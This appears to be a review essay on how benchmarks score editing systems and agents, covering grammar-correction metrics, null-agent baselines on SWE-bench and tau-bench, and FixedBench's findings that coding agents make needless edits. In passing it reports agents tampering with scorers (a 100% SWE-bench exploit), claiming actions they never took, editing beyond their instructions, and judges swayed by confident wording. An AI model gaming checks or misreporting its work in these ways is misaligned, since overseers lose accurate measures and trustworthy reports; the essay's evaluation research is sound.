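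MAEGE is limited too, because every edit in it is valid, so it contains none of the strange errors a machine might introduce, and because it treats all errors as equally bad. It also favors the grammar checker, since no sentence in the test departs far from the intended meaning, whereas a grammar checker would give a perfect score to a system that replaced a difficult paragraph with "Thank you."

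### When the systems got better

The 2014 systems were weak by later standards. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, repeated the exercise on the same essays with 12 neural systems, including GPT-3.5. They added the unedited text and two human corrections, one with minimal edits and one with sentences also rewritten for fluency. They call the dataset SEEDA.

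Three native speakers ranked whole sentences, with an agreement of 0.41. They also marked whether each edit was valid and whether each error was fixed, and the researchers calculated an F0.5 score from those marks.

The unedited text came last of 15 in both rankings. In the edit-based ranking, this is partly due to the scoring method, which gives an F0.5 of zero to a text with errors and no edits. The whole-sentence ranking had no such rule, but the unedited text still scored far below the weakest system (−0.99 against −0.30 on the TrueSkill scale). The fluent human rewrite came first, GPT-3.5 second and the minimal human correction fifth.

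Kobayashi and colleagues calculated each metric's correlation with human judgments for 12 main candidates (11 systems and the minimal human correction), and then again after adding the extreme cases. SOME and IMPARA are language models that use no references. SOME is trained on human ratings of grammar, fluency and meaning, and IMPARA is trained to estimate how much an edit matters. ERRANT extracts edits automatically and calculates F0.5.

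| Metric | 12 main candidates (r) | With the unedited text (r) | With the fluent rewrite and GPT-3.5 (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0.5, contest scorer | 0.791 | 0.928 | −0.239 |
| F0.5, ERRANT | 0.697 | 0.925 | −0.502 |
| GLEU | 0.847 | 0.957 | −0.039 |
| SOME | 0.892 | 0.965 | 0.931 |
| IMPARA | 0.911 | 0.975 | 0.932 |

Adding the unedited text makes every metric look better because it gives each one a large, easy difference to get right. F0.5 always ranks the unedited text last. That was too harsh in 2015, when people preferred the unedited essays to the output of two of the 12 systems, but by 2024 people preferred every system's output. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore advise leaving the unedited text out when comparing metrics, which is sensible for that purpose. However, a high correlation on their main candidates does not show a developer whether the metric would detect a harmful editor.

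Adding the two fluent versions has the opposite effect. People liked them best, but they share few edits with the minimal references, so F0.5 scores them low. Adding eleven more minimal references raised the contest scorer's correlation only from −0.239 to −0.172. The reference-based metrics were also poor at ranking systems that people rated similarly. Within groups of four neighbouring systems in the human ranking, their correlations were often near zero or negative.

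Even the same person can judge a correction differently depending on whether they rate its individual edits or the whole sentence. In one example, a student had asked, in broken English, whether people with a hereditary disease should keep it secret or inform their relatives. The annotator rated two corrections equally when judging individual edits, but ranked one first and the other fifth when judging whole sentences. The top-ranked correction preserved the question, while the other changed the second half to "a secret from their relatives", which is grammatical but drops the choice the student was asking about.

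### Metrics that tolerate rewriting

Newer metrics are designed to recognise good rewrites without requiring a match. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, trained one, SURE, on pairs of corrections that three language models had compared, keeping only the pairs on which all three agreed. Some pairs included a free rewrite. The next table shows how often four metrics picked the same correction as SEEDA's human judges, who ranked whole sentences.

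| Metric | Rewriting system against conservative system | Two conservative systems |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5, ERRANT | 42.0% | 55.7% |
| SOME | 68.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as a judge | 69.9% | 54.4% |
| SURE | 72.3% | 61.0% |

SURE is best in both columns, but it agrees with people on only six in ten choices between conservative editors. When Ryu and colleagues added rewrites to its training data, its accuracy rose by 2.1 points on comparisons between the two kinds of system but fell by 3.7 points on comparisons between conservative editors.

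*Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) had tested GPT-4 as a judge on the same data. When asked to focus on fluency, GPT-4 matched people's choices 82% of the time on the main candidates and 80% after the researchers added the fluent versions, according to figures that Ryu and colleagues reproduce. Those percentages aren't broken down by type of system, so they can't be compared with the table.

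Metrics can also use references and still handle rewriting. *JELV* (2025) describes a model that judges whether each edit is valid, and a metric with an adjustable penalty for over-correction. In the comparison by Ryu and colleagues, a later version of this metric had a Pearson correlation of 0.967 with the edit-based ranking, and 0.946 when the fluent versions were included. F0.5 therefore seems to collapse because its references omit valid edits, rather than because it counts edits.

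Developers still use F0.5 when trying to limit over-correction by language models. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has a model correct a sentence several times and combines the versions by majority vote on each edit, which raised the ERRANT score. The paper relies on ERRANT because SOME and IMPARA, although closer to human judgement, can't show how much a system over-corrects. That reason is fair, but an ERRANT score falls for both needless changes and welcome rewrites, so a higher score could mean that the model makes fewer needless changes or fewer good rewrites.

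Researchers who study the revision of scientific papers have run into the same conflict. Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*, gave six models 258 paragraphs, each with two alternative instructions for revising it, and compared the results with the authors' own revisions. They also scored the unedited paragraphs:

| Metric | Unedited paragraphs | Best model |
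|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 66.0 | 51.7 |
| ROUGE-L | 78.3 | 69.5 |
| BERTScore | 95.95 | 94.80 |
| SARI | 60.6 | 45.1 |
| GLEU | 25.8 | 32.7 |

GLEU was the only similarity metric tested that scored any model above an unchanged copy of the text. BERTScore did not, even though it compares word meanings as a neural network represents them. The unchanged copy scored above 33.3 on SARI, which is odd because that is the most it can earn for keeping words. The scorer must also have given it credit for not adding or not deleting words.

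Ten experienced readers of scientific papers then compared the models' revisions in pairs. They ranked CoEdIT-XL last, although it beat four of the other five models on BLEU and three on ROUGE-L. Jourdan and colleagues found that the model mostly fixed grammar and typing errors, and sometimes deleted too much. The readers preferred GPT-4o outright in 58% of its comparisons. Their agreement on preferences was only 0.33, so the overall ranking leaves out a good deal of disagreement among them.

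### What the raters can see

These studies asked people different questions, and the place of the unedited text depends partly on how the researchers asked.

| Study | Judges | What they saw besides the candidates | Place of the unedited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoles and colleagues | 3 | The source and a reference | 5th of 13, leaving out the human correction |
| Grundkiewicz and colleagues | 8 | The source in context, with edits highlighted | 11th of 13 |
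| Kobayashi and colleagues | 3 | The source in context | 15th of 15 |
| Jourdan and colleagues | 10 | The source and an instruction | Not a candidate |

Chollampatt and Ng warn that showing judges a reference can bias them toward corrections that resemble it. This bias brings the problem of reference coverage into the human ranking that researchers use to test reference-based metrics.

Leaving out the original hides how often editing was a mistake. The readers in the study of scientific revision could say that neither revision was acceptable, but they never chose between a revision and the untouched paragraph, so their preferences show only which model edits best. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) also has no option for judging the writer's own sentence best. When a model's correction differs from the reference, two language models decide whether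 the reference is better, the correction is better or both are equally valid, and people settle disagreements.

When the unedited original is among the candidates, judges can usually tell which one it is. Grundkiewicz and colleagues coloured inserted and replaced words and crossed out deleted ones, so the original was the sentence with no markings. Highlighting helps a judge notice a small change in a long text, but it could also make an untouched sentence look like skipped work next to a careful edit. None of the studies in the table compared judgements with and without highlighting. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which audits AI judges of edited images, likewise notes that cues tied to the edited region remain largely unexplored.

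Some evidence suggests that people don't reward change for its own sake. In the study with highlighting, judges who had a preference chose the unedited sentence over IPN's version 78% of the time and over NTHU's version 57% of the time. But those edits often introduced errors, and a bias toward change would be easier to see where both versions are correct.

In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues showed 69 readers with machine-learning expertise three abstracts of the same paper: the human original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Readers rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness. They could not reliably tell which was which, but their guesses about each abstract's origin affected their ratings. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters also tended to prefer text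 improved by a language model, mainly because it was clearer and more exciting, though they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases.

AI judges respond to wording as well. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had language models review two versions of the same paper that differed only in style. The models preferred the more confident version in 36% of comparisons and the less confident one in 4%, with no preference in the rest. They preferred native-sounding English in 17% of comparisons and non-native English in 21%, a difference that could easily be chance, so they don't seem to favour every kind of polishing. An agent could still raise its score with such a judge by making a text sound more confident without correcting anything.

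Ryu and colleagues checked whether their AI judges favored rewrites too often. In 12 pairs where the human annotators agreed on a winner, the annotators chose the rewrite ten times and the AI judges chose it eight times. This suggests that any bias is not toward rewrites, but 12 pairs are too few to measure it.

A judge may prefer a text because its wording is better or because someone has revised it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) separates these preferences by attaching a note to an answer without changing the answer. "Refinement" is one of the seven biases it tests in this and similar ways. Anyone building an editing benchmark could run the same check on the null action by giving a judge two identical files with one labelled as edited, so that any difference in the scores would come from the label.

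## When tests and final-state checks pass an agent that did nothing

Readers often disagree about which wording is better, so many benchmarks for coding and office agents grade the outcome of an edit instead. They run tests on the edited program, or they compare the final database of a booking system or set of accounts with the one a correct agent would have left. An agent that does nothing leaves the starting state unchanged, so its score depends on how many checks that state already passes.

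### SWE-bench's two groups of tests

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, along with the patches that resolved them. Its scorer uses two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the developers' patch is in place.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the patch.

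An agent resolves a task only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. The untouched code passes all the pass-to-pass tests but none of the fail-to-pass tests, so the null action scores zero. With only the pass-to-pass tests, the null action would get full marks on every task. The pass-to-pass tests are still needed because an agent could otherwise get full marks for fixing the bug while breaking the rest of the program.

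*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of a similar benchmark with the same two lists of tests, calls a task valid if all solutions that satisfy the instruction pass and all others fail. Doing nothing is the easiest wrong solution to try. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried it on 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that developers had screened for quality. The untouched code failed in all three repeats on 138 of them. The verdicts on the other two changed between repeats, so the researchers excluded them.

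Loosening a task's tests can let an agent that did nothing pass, because a loose enough test would also accept the original bug. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), researchers had a language model loosen tests that were so specific they rejected reasonable fixes. They kept a revision only if at least one test still failed on the unfixed code, the reference fix passed every test, and patches that had resolved the original task still resolved the revised one.

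### Refactoring and speed-ups

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. The tests should give the same results before and after, so there may be no fail-to-pass tests, and the untouched code passes every test. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that leaving a program unchanged may preserve its behaviour but fail to perform the requested transformation. A refactoring benchmark therefore needs at least one check that the original code does not pass.

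The refactoring tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026) have an average of 18 tests, which check that the program still works, and 17 written criteria, which cover matters such as whether the agent removed functions that the new structure makes obsolete. An agent must pass the tests and meet all the mandatory criteria. If the task is to merge three copies of a function, an agent that does nothing passes the existing tests but leaves all three copies in the code.

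*AGIBenchmark* (2026) makes a similar check by running the code. In one group of tasks, the agent must refactor several functions to use the same parser, a component that reads structured text. The scorer replaces the shared parser with an altered one and checks whether the functions' behavior changes. A function that behaves as before still has its own parsing code, which shows that the agent didn't refactor it.

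These extra checks can reveal large differences that behaviour tests would miss, because unrefactored code still passes its old tests. In *CodeTaste* (2026), alignment between agents' refactorings and the intended ones was as high as 70% when the instructions described the refactorings in detail, but below 8% when agents had to work out for themselves what to refactor.

When an agent is asked to make a program faster, an evaluator can measure the change directly. *FrontierRefactor* (2026) requires the agent to preserve the program's behaviour and speed it up by more than the normal variation between runs, so an unchanged program cannot pass because of a lucky measurement. An agent that did nothing would preserve behaviour on all 60 tasks but speed up none of the programs. The top models preserved behaviour in all three attempts on 65% to 73% of the tasks, but consistently sped up the program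 on only 17% to 32%.

Doing nothing would also have left users better off than 208 of the submissions (19.3%), which made the program slower. One agent's version of an image parser ran about 30 times slower than the original. A score with a minimum of zero, such as F-beta, would hide this harm.

### Partial credit for checks that already passed

Suppose a company checks a cloud storage configuration against ten security policies. The file complies with nine of them, but it leaves the storage open to the public. An evaluator could score an edit by the share of checks that pass afterwards, or give credit only when all ten pass. Another option is to count only what changed:

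Net credit = (checks newly passed − checks newly broken) / checks that failed at the start

| What the agent did | Partial credit | All-or-nothing | Net credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Closed public access | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Closed public access and broke one other check | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Closed public access and broke two other checks | 80% | 0 | −1 |
| Left public access open and broke one other check | 80% | 0 | −1 |

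Partial credit gives an agent 90% for leaving the file untouched. Net credit is the improvement score with that 90% as the null baseline.

All-or-nothing scoring gives the untouched file zero. But like exact match, it can't distinguish doing nothing from doing harm, and it ignores partial success. If the file had failed three checks and the agent had fixed two, the agent would get zero, whereas its net credit would be 0.67. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore suitable for deciding whether an edit is ready to use, but less suitable for showing a developer whether an agent is improving.

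Net credit also has a weakness, because it treats all checks as equally important. An agent that closes public access but breaks a rule about naming files gets zero, though most companies would prefer its version to the original.

A developer may not notice that a metric rewards doing nothing until a null agent outscores a real one. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening with an agent that converts Oracle databases to PostgreSQL. An empty migration, which converted nothing, outscored the agent on every headline metric the team had published until then. The team also concluded that installing without errors proves little, and an empty migration would presumably do so too. When they compared the behaviour of 216 converted units with that of a real Oracle database, 108 were demonstrably correct. They now run a null agent on a metric before letting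 any automated process optimise it.

### Impossible requests on τ-bench and WebArena

On some tasks, the correct final state is the same as the starting state. τ-bench, a benchmark from the software company Sierra, tests customer-service agents that can look up and change records. A simulated customer makes a request, and the scorer compares the final database with the correct one. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules forbid.

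Zhu and colleagues found that impossible requests made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent passed these tasks if it left the database unchanged, so an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

The GPT-4o agent's score is hard to interpret without a breakdown, because the agent could have refused nearly all the impossible requests and completed almost none of the possible ones, or the reverse. Separate scores for the two kinds of task, like GitHub's MustHave and MustAvoid scores, would show how the agent did on each and make it possible to identify the null agent.

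Measures of reliability make the do-nothing agent look even better. On agent benchmarks, pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent passes in all k attempts. A model's pass^k stays level or falls as k rises, because each attempt is another chance to make a mistake. The do-nothing agent scores 38% for any k, according to the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, UIUC Kang Lab's online repository for the study by Zhu's team.

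Another trivial agent scored 40% by copying the contents of the database into its replies. It passed all the impossible requests because it left the database unchanged, and it passed the 2% of airline tasks that only required the reply to contain specific text from the database.

Real agents often fail because they change something they should not have changed, a mistake the null agent never makes. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed attempts on τ-bench and found that, on the airline tasks, each additional wrong step that changed the database cut the odds of success by up to 92%.

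WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites and labels some tasks "N/A" because no valid answer exists. Zhu and colleagues found that the AI judge for these tasks accepted an empty reply. This is easier to fix than the τ-bench problem because the reply is what the agent has to deliver, so the scorer could require the agent to state that the task is impossible.

Ordinary scoring errors can also reward an agent that produces nothing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a WildClawBench task in which an agent had to summarise a chapter. The agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The submission received a perfect score even though the benchmark's own check marked it invalid.

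### τ-bench after the patch

UIUC Kang Lab later announced a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38% on τ-bench, but the announcement doesn't explain how the patch works. Sierra has since expanded the benchmark twice. The newer release, *𝜏³-Bench*, adds banking tasks and voice conversations, corrects wrong answers and ambiguous instructions in the older tasks, and tightens the criteria for passing them. The *τ-Bench* project page reports more than 75 task fixes.

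An agent that does nothing still gets full marks on 23 of the 146 airline and banking tasks that Zhang and colleagues audited. On 24 tasks, all from the airline set, the reference solution makes no change to the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. The scorer can also require certain information in the agent's messages, but it does so on only one of the 24. Zhang's team call the benchmark τ²-bench, but their audit includes the banking tasks that Sierra introduced with τ³-bench, so it probably covers the corrected airline tasks too.

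The original airline set had 50 tasks. If the current one does too, an agent that does nothing would score 46%, higher than the 38% that led to the patch. GPT-5's published airline score of 62.5% would then close only about 31% of the gap between that and a perfect score, although GPT-5's score may come from an earlier version of the tasks.

The null baseline can also vary between implementations of the same benchmark. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, adds plain-language goals to the airline tasks and uses a language model to judge whether the agent met them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Sierra's official scorer doesn't count such goals toward the result. A silent agent might therefore fail a task in the institute's version and pass it in Sierra's, depending on how strictly the model judges silence, which WebArena's judge accepted.

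Removing faulty tasks doesn't necessarily help either. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version from Princeton University, keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks and drops those with wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or answers that contradict the airline's policy. A task with none of these faults can still pass an agent that does nothing.

### Running a null agent before release

To help developers find such problems, Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, based on their own experience and on 17 widely used benchmarks. Among other things, it recommends providing a program that completes every task, checking parts of the system that should not change, and publishing the score of a trivial agent. When they applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, seven had flaws in their tasks and seven had flaws in their scoring. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, and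 BIRD, which tests database queries, were among those that did not report a trivial agent's score.

Several teams ran a null agent in 2026:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks checked | Tasks with full marks for the null action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anchor* (2026) | Business software | 300 | 0 |
| *CFAgentBench* (2026) | Construction finance | 40 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixes | 138 | 0 |
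| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 33 | 0 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 39 | 0 |
| τ²-bench | Airline and banking service | 146 | 23 |

The developers of the first two benchmarks ran the check themselves, and the other four rows come from Zhang and colleagues. The check only requires running the scorer on the starting state. *Anchor* notes that it catches tasks that are already solved at the start and scorers that fail to detect missing work.

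A null score of zero means little if no solution can pass, so evaluators also need to run a known-good solution. On *Anchor* and *CFAgentBench*, the known-good solution passed every task. On 22 of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks, the reference solution failed in the setup Zhang's team used, and another 11 tasks either gave no verdict or would not build. The null action would also have failed on most of those tasks, but only because the environment was broken. Zhang's team attributed these failures to their own setup and left the tasks out.

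The known-good solution can also score no better than doing nothing. *EffiPair* (2026) reran the expert patches from SWE-Perf, a benchmark for making programs faster. On the equipment used for the reruns, the expert patches for eight of the 140 tasks produced a measured gain of 0.0% in all three runs, although the benchmark had recorded gains of 2.9% to 20.8%.

Both checks matter even more when AI writes the scorer. Zhang and colleagues had seven coding agents, all running the same model, write scorers for the 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. The agents' scorers correctly rejected the null action on 64% to 94% of the tasks but accepted the reference solution on only 30% to 42%, partly because some agents often failed to deliver a working scorer. A developer who tested only the null action would have thought the best of these scorers were nearly reliable, even though they failed to accept most of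 the reference solutions.

A scorer can pass both checks and still be too lenient. On 33 τ²-bench tasks, the benchmark's scorer rejected the null action but accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. It caught about half of these near-misses on average. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the reference patch still earned full marks after one block of changes was removed. An agent can also tamper with the scorer. One exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent's patch could modify.

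### Checking what should stay the same

A final-state check that covers only the requested change misses damage elsewhere, just as tests often miss edits outside the code they cover. In the storage example, an agent could pass a rule against public storage by deleting the storage. The evaluator needs a separate check that the storage and its contents still exist.

Checks on unaffected parts cannot lower the null action's score, because doing nothing passes them all. An evaluation needs to combine them with a check for the required change, as SWE-bench does with its two groups of tests. *Agent-Diff* (2026) does this by comparing a system before and after the agent's work and defining success as the expected change in its state, so an untouched system fails when the task requires a change.

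The final state can also contain false information that the agent entered. In *Anchor*, agents fill in purchase orders and can edit the price of each item. A scorer that used those prices would reward an agent for entering low ones, so the benchmark's scorer calculates the cost from the suppliers' original offers and separately checks that the agent entered the right price.

### Evidence for a refusal

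When the right response is to refuse, the final state can't show whether the agent had a good reason. Requiring an explanation would fail a silent agent, but it tests what the agent says rather than what it did. An agent could tell a customer that a ticket can't be changed even though it never opened the booking. Another might look up the booking, find the rule and refuse correctly, but fail because its wording doesn't match the phrase in the answer key.

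The objection is sound for claims about changes. Zhang and colleagues' scorers give the database priority over the conversation because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. Even a tool's confirmation may be false. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a medical-records benchmark in which a tool returns a message that a request has been carried out, although no code makes the change.

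For refusals, an evaluator can judge the agent's conduct from its tool calls. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called SafeActBench. In 175 of its 656 cases, the agent passes only if it obtains the facts that justify making no change and then leaves the system alone. The scorer follows fixed rules and checks which record each fact came from, so looking up one customer's charge doesn't count as evidence about another's. An agent that did nothing would fail because it never investigated.

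Lin's team tested ten combinations of model and agent software, which passed 34% to 73% of these cases. The same systems were right 78% to 98% of the time when they were given a proposed action and asked only whether to allow, block or defer it. GLM-5.2 running in ZCode had the largest gap, scoring 97.7% on the judgements and 34.3% on the investigations. Scoring only the final decision would have missed much of this weakness.

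Tool calls are also imperfect evidence, because they show what information the agent had but, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, not what the model relied on. An agent could learn to run the expected lookups and then refuse every request. To guard against this, SafeActBench includes 131 cases in which the agent should gather the facts and then take exactly one action. An agent that always refused would pass none of them. The ten systems passed 31% to 61%.

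Explanations still matter to the person who made the request. A customer needs to know why a ticket can't be changed, and a programmer whose reported bug no longer exists needs to know that the agent looked for it. An evaluator can grade the explanation separately, so a convincing message can't make up for an investigation that never happened.

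## Tasks where the right answer is no change

A request for a change can be mistaken. The bug may already be gone, the reviewer may have misread a correct table, or the user may only have wanted an explanation. Most editing benchmarks contain no such requests. Every SWE-bench task, for example, needs an edit, so an agent never loses points for deciding to make one. Two agents that fix the same bugs get the same score, even if one would also rewrite working code whenever somebody complained about it.

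An evaluator can tell these agents apart by adding tasks whose correct result is the untouched artifact. An agent that does nothing scores 100% on these tasks, so they need to be mixed with tasks that require a change. The two kinds should look alike to the agent. If every no-change task came with a vague complaint and every other task with a detailed bug report, an agent could pass based on the wording of the request alone. The closest match uses the same request for two versions of the same artifact, only one of which needs a change.

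### One issue, three versions of the code

Gloaguen and colleagues built FixedBench this way in May 2026, from 200 randomly chosen issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agent always gets the original issue text, but the code can be in one of three states:

- Unfixed: the bug is still there, as in an ordinary SWE-bench task.
- Fixed: the developers' own patch is already in place, and all the tests pass.
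- Partly fixed: a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, has tried to fix the bug, but its patch fails the tests. This version covers 150 issues.

An agent abstains if its patch makes no meaningful change to the code. The scorer ignores comments, documentation and tests, so an agent can add a test for the old bug and still count as abstaining. Abstention is correct on fixed code and incorrect on the other two versions.

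Gloaguen's team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, each in a coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex. When given only the issue text, the models needlessly edited code that was already fixed in 35% to 65% of cases. The team calls this action bias, a tendency to act when doing nothing would be right.

The original setup made correct abstention easier, because the fix was the latest entry in the project's version history and the agent could run the code straight away. When the researchers deleted the history and left the agent to install the software itself, correct abstention fell from 65.0% to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Adding a test that showed the bug was gone raised the rates to 72.7% and 70.0%, but the models still made needless edits in more than a quarter of cases.

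More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini abstained correctly 61.5% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error of about 7 points. In the main experiment, the same model abstained 60.5% of the time at the highest effort. The two results at the highest effort therefore differed by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3-point difference between the lowest and highest efforts.

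### Telling the agent that it may stop

Gloaguen and colleagues tried four prompts:

- Issue: the issue text and nothing else.
- Edit: a request to edit the code to address the issue.
- Reproduce: an instruction to reproduce the bug first and then fix it.
- Abstain or fix: an instruction to try to reproduce the bug, then either fix it or, if it is no longer there, say so and change nothing.

The edit prompt lowered GPT-5.4 mini's correct abstention rate from 60.5% to 36.5%, and the abstain-or-fix prompt raised it to 88.5%. Asking only for reproduction did not help. Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 65%, and GPT-5.4 mini dropped to 47.5%, perhaps because the prompt still ended by telling the agent to fix the issue.

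The logs of Sonnet 4.6's runs help explain the difference. The researchers read 50 of them, defined ten kinds of behaviour, and had GPT-5.4 label the logs. Its labels agreed fairly well with their own. The table covers runs where the code was already fixed and the model was given only the issue text.

| What the agent did | Runs that left the code alone | Runs that edited it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the version history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
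| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Recognised that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

In about a quarter of the runs with needless edits, the agent found that the bug was gone but changed the code anyway. In 87.1% of those runs it fixed something other than the reported problem, and in 47.1% it made a change that didn't affect the program's behavior. GPT-5.4 labeled changes as having no effect more often than the human readers did.

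The agent sometimes edited the code even after recognising that the bug was already fixed. With the reproduce prompt, it recognised the fix in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in 65.5%. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, the figures were 81.0% and 80.5%. The main difference between the prompts was that the abstain-or-fix prompt described stopping as an acceptable result.

ETH SRI Lab, the research group behind FixedBench, gives other examples in a blog post. GPT-5.4 mini edited a database tool before running any tests or looking at the version history. GLM-5 found the commit that had fixed the reported bug, then changed unrelated code to fix a bug that didn't exist. The post uses a different sample, with 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from less well-known projects, and its abstention rates are lower. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 24% of cases, and in 77% when told that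 it could. The prompt had a similar effect in both samples, but the model abstained at different rates without it, so abstention rates are hard to compare unless the tasks are the same.

A prompt that allows the agent to stop also makes the test easier. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents that exceed their instructions, describes the same difficulty with prompts that spell out what the agent may touch. In its example, a user asks for a messy folder to be tidied, and the folder contains two junk files, some project files and the only copy of the company's production passwords. If the prompt lists the files the agent may delete, the agent only has to match names against the list, whereas a real user would expect it to work out the limits itself. A developer can reasonably add the abstain-or-fix instruction to a working system, but an evaluator who wants to know how an agent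 behaves without the instruction has to leave it out.

### A combined score

The simplest way to combine paired tasks is to average the two success rates:

Combined score = (correct abstention rate on fixed code + resolution rate on unfixed code) / 2

An agent that never edits anything scores 100 on the fixed code and 0 on the buggy code, for an average of 50. An agent that fixes every real bug but also edits every piece of fixed code gets the same average. To score above 50, an agent has to behave differently on the buggy and fixed versions.

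With the edit prompt, GPT-5.4 mini abstained correctly on 36.5% of the fixed versions and resolved 69.0% of the unfixed ones, for a combined score of 52.8. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, it abstained correctly on 88.5% and resolved 65.5%, for a combined score of 77.0. The edit prompt had the highest resolution rate of the four prompts on unfixed code, so a developer who relied on an ordinary benchmark might have chosen it even though its combined score was the worst. The differences in resolution rate were small enough to be chance, unlike the differences in abstention.

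An equal average assumes that half of all reports concern bugs that somebody has already fixed. For any other share s, the expected score is:

Score = s × correct abstention rate + (1 − s) × resolution rate

The null action scores s, because it is right on every fixed report and wrong on the rest. It overtakes an agent when s is higher than:

Break-even share = resolution rate / (resolution rate + needless edit rate)

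The needless edit rate is 100% minus the correct abstention rate. For GPT-5.4 mini with the edit prompt, the break-even share of out-of-date reports is 69.0 / (69.0 + 63.5), or about 52%. Above that share, returning every file untouched scores better than using the model.

| Agent and prompt | Correct abstention | Resolution | Combined score | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | – |
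| Sonnet 4.6, issue | 65.0% | 72.0% | 68.5 | 67% |
| Sonnet 4.6, edit | 56.5% | 70.0% | 63.3 | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6, reproduce | 65.5% | 71.5% | 68.5 | 67% |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76.5 | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, issue | 60.5% | 60.8% | 60.7 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, edit | 36.5% | 69.0% | 52.8 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reproduce | 47.5% | 67.5% | 57.5 | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 88.5% | 65.5% | 77.0 | 85% |

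Gloaguen and colleagues cite an estimate by Cavalcanti and colleagues (2013) that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports. At that share, GPT-5.4 mini with the edit prompt would score 53.1 and the null action 49.0. Without the version history and a working setup, the agent's correct abstention rate falls to 30.5% and the break-even share to just under 50%, so it would barely outscore the null action.

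The comparison probably makes the agent look worse than it is. A duplicate report may describe a bug that is still open, so the share of reports about bugs already fixed must be lower than the share of duplicates, and 49% is the top of a range.

The break-even share also depends on how much harm a needless edit does compared with a missed fix. For the edit prompt, the share is 52% if the two are equally harmful, 81% if a needless edit does a quarter as much harm, and 35% if it does twice as much. The last two figures assume that a failed attempt on unfixed code does no more harm than leaving the bug alone.

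### When an earlier fix was wrong

The combined score doesn't show how often the models wrongly leave partly fixed code unchanged. With only the issue text, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left 70.7% of these programs alone and GPT-5.4 mini left 77.3%. The abstain-or-fix prompt raised these rates to 81.3% and 93.6%. In the blog post, which used failed patches from GPT-5.4 nano, the corresponding rates were 70% and 94%.

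Both models were in fact more likely to leave partly fixed code alone than fully fixed code:

| Model and prompt | Abstained on fixed code (correct) | Abstained on partly fixed code (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, issue | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, issue | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 88.5% | 93.6% |

The two columns cover different issues, since the partly fixed ones are all issues that GPT-5 nano failed to solve. But an agent that could tell a good fix from a bad one should still have a much higher rate in the first column than in the second. The abstain-or-fix prompt made the models more willing to stop, but these figures provide no evidence that it made them better at judging whether the code worked.

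Both models resolved far fewer issues when an earlier agent's failed patch was in place, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 27.3% of the issues without the patch and 8.7% with it. GPT-5.4 mini resolved 24.4% without it and 5.3% with it.

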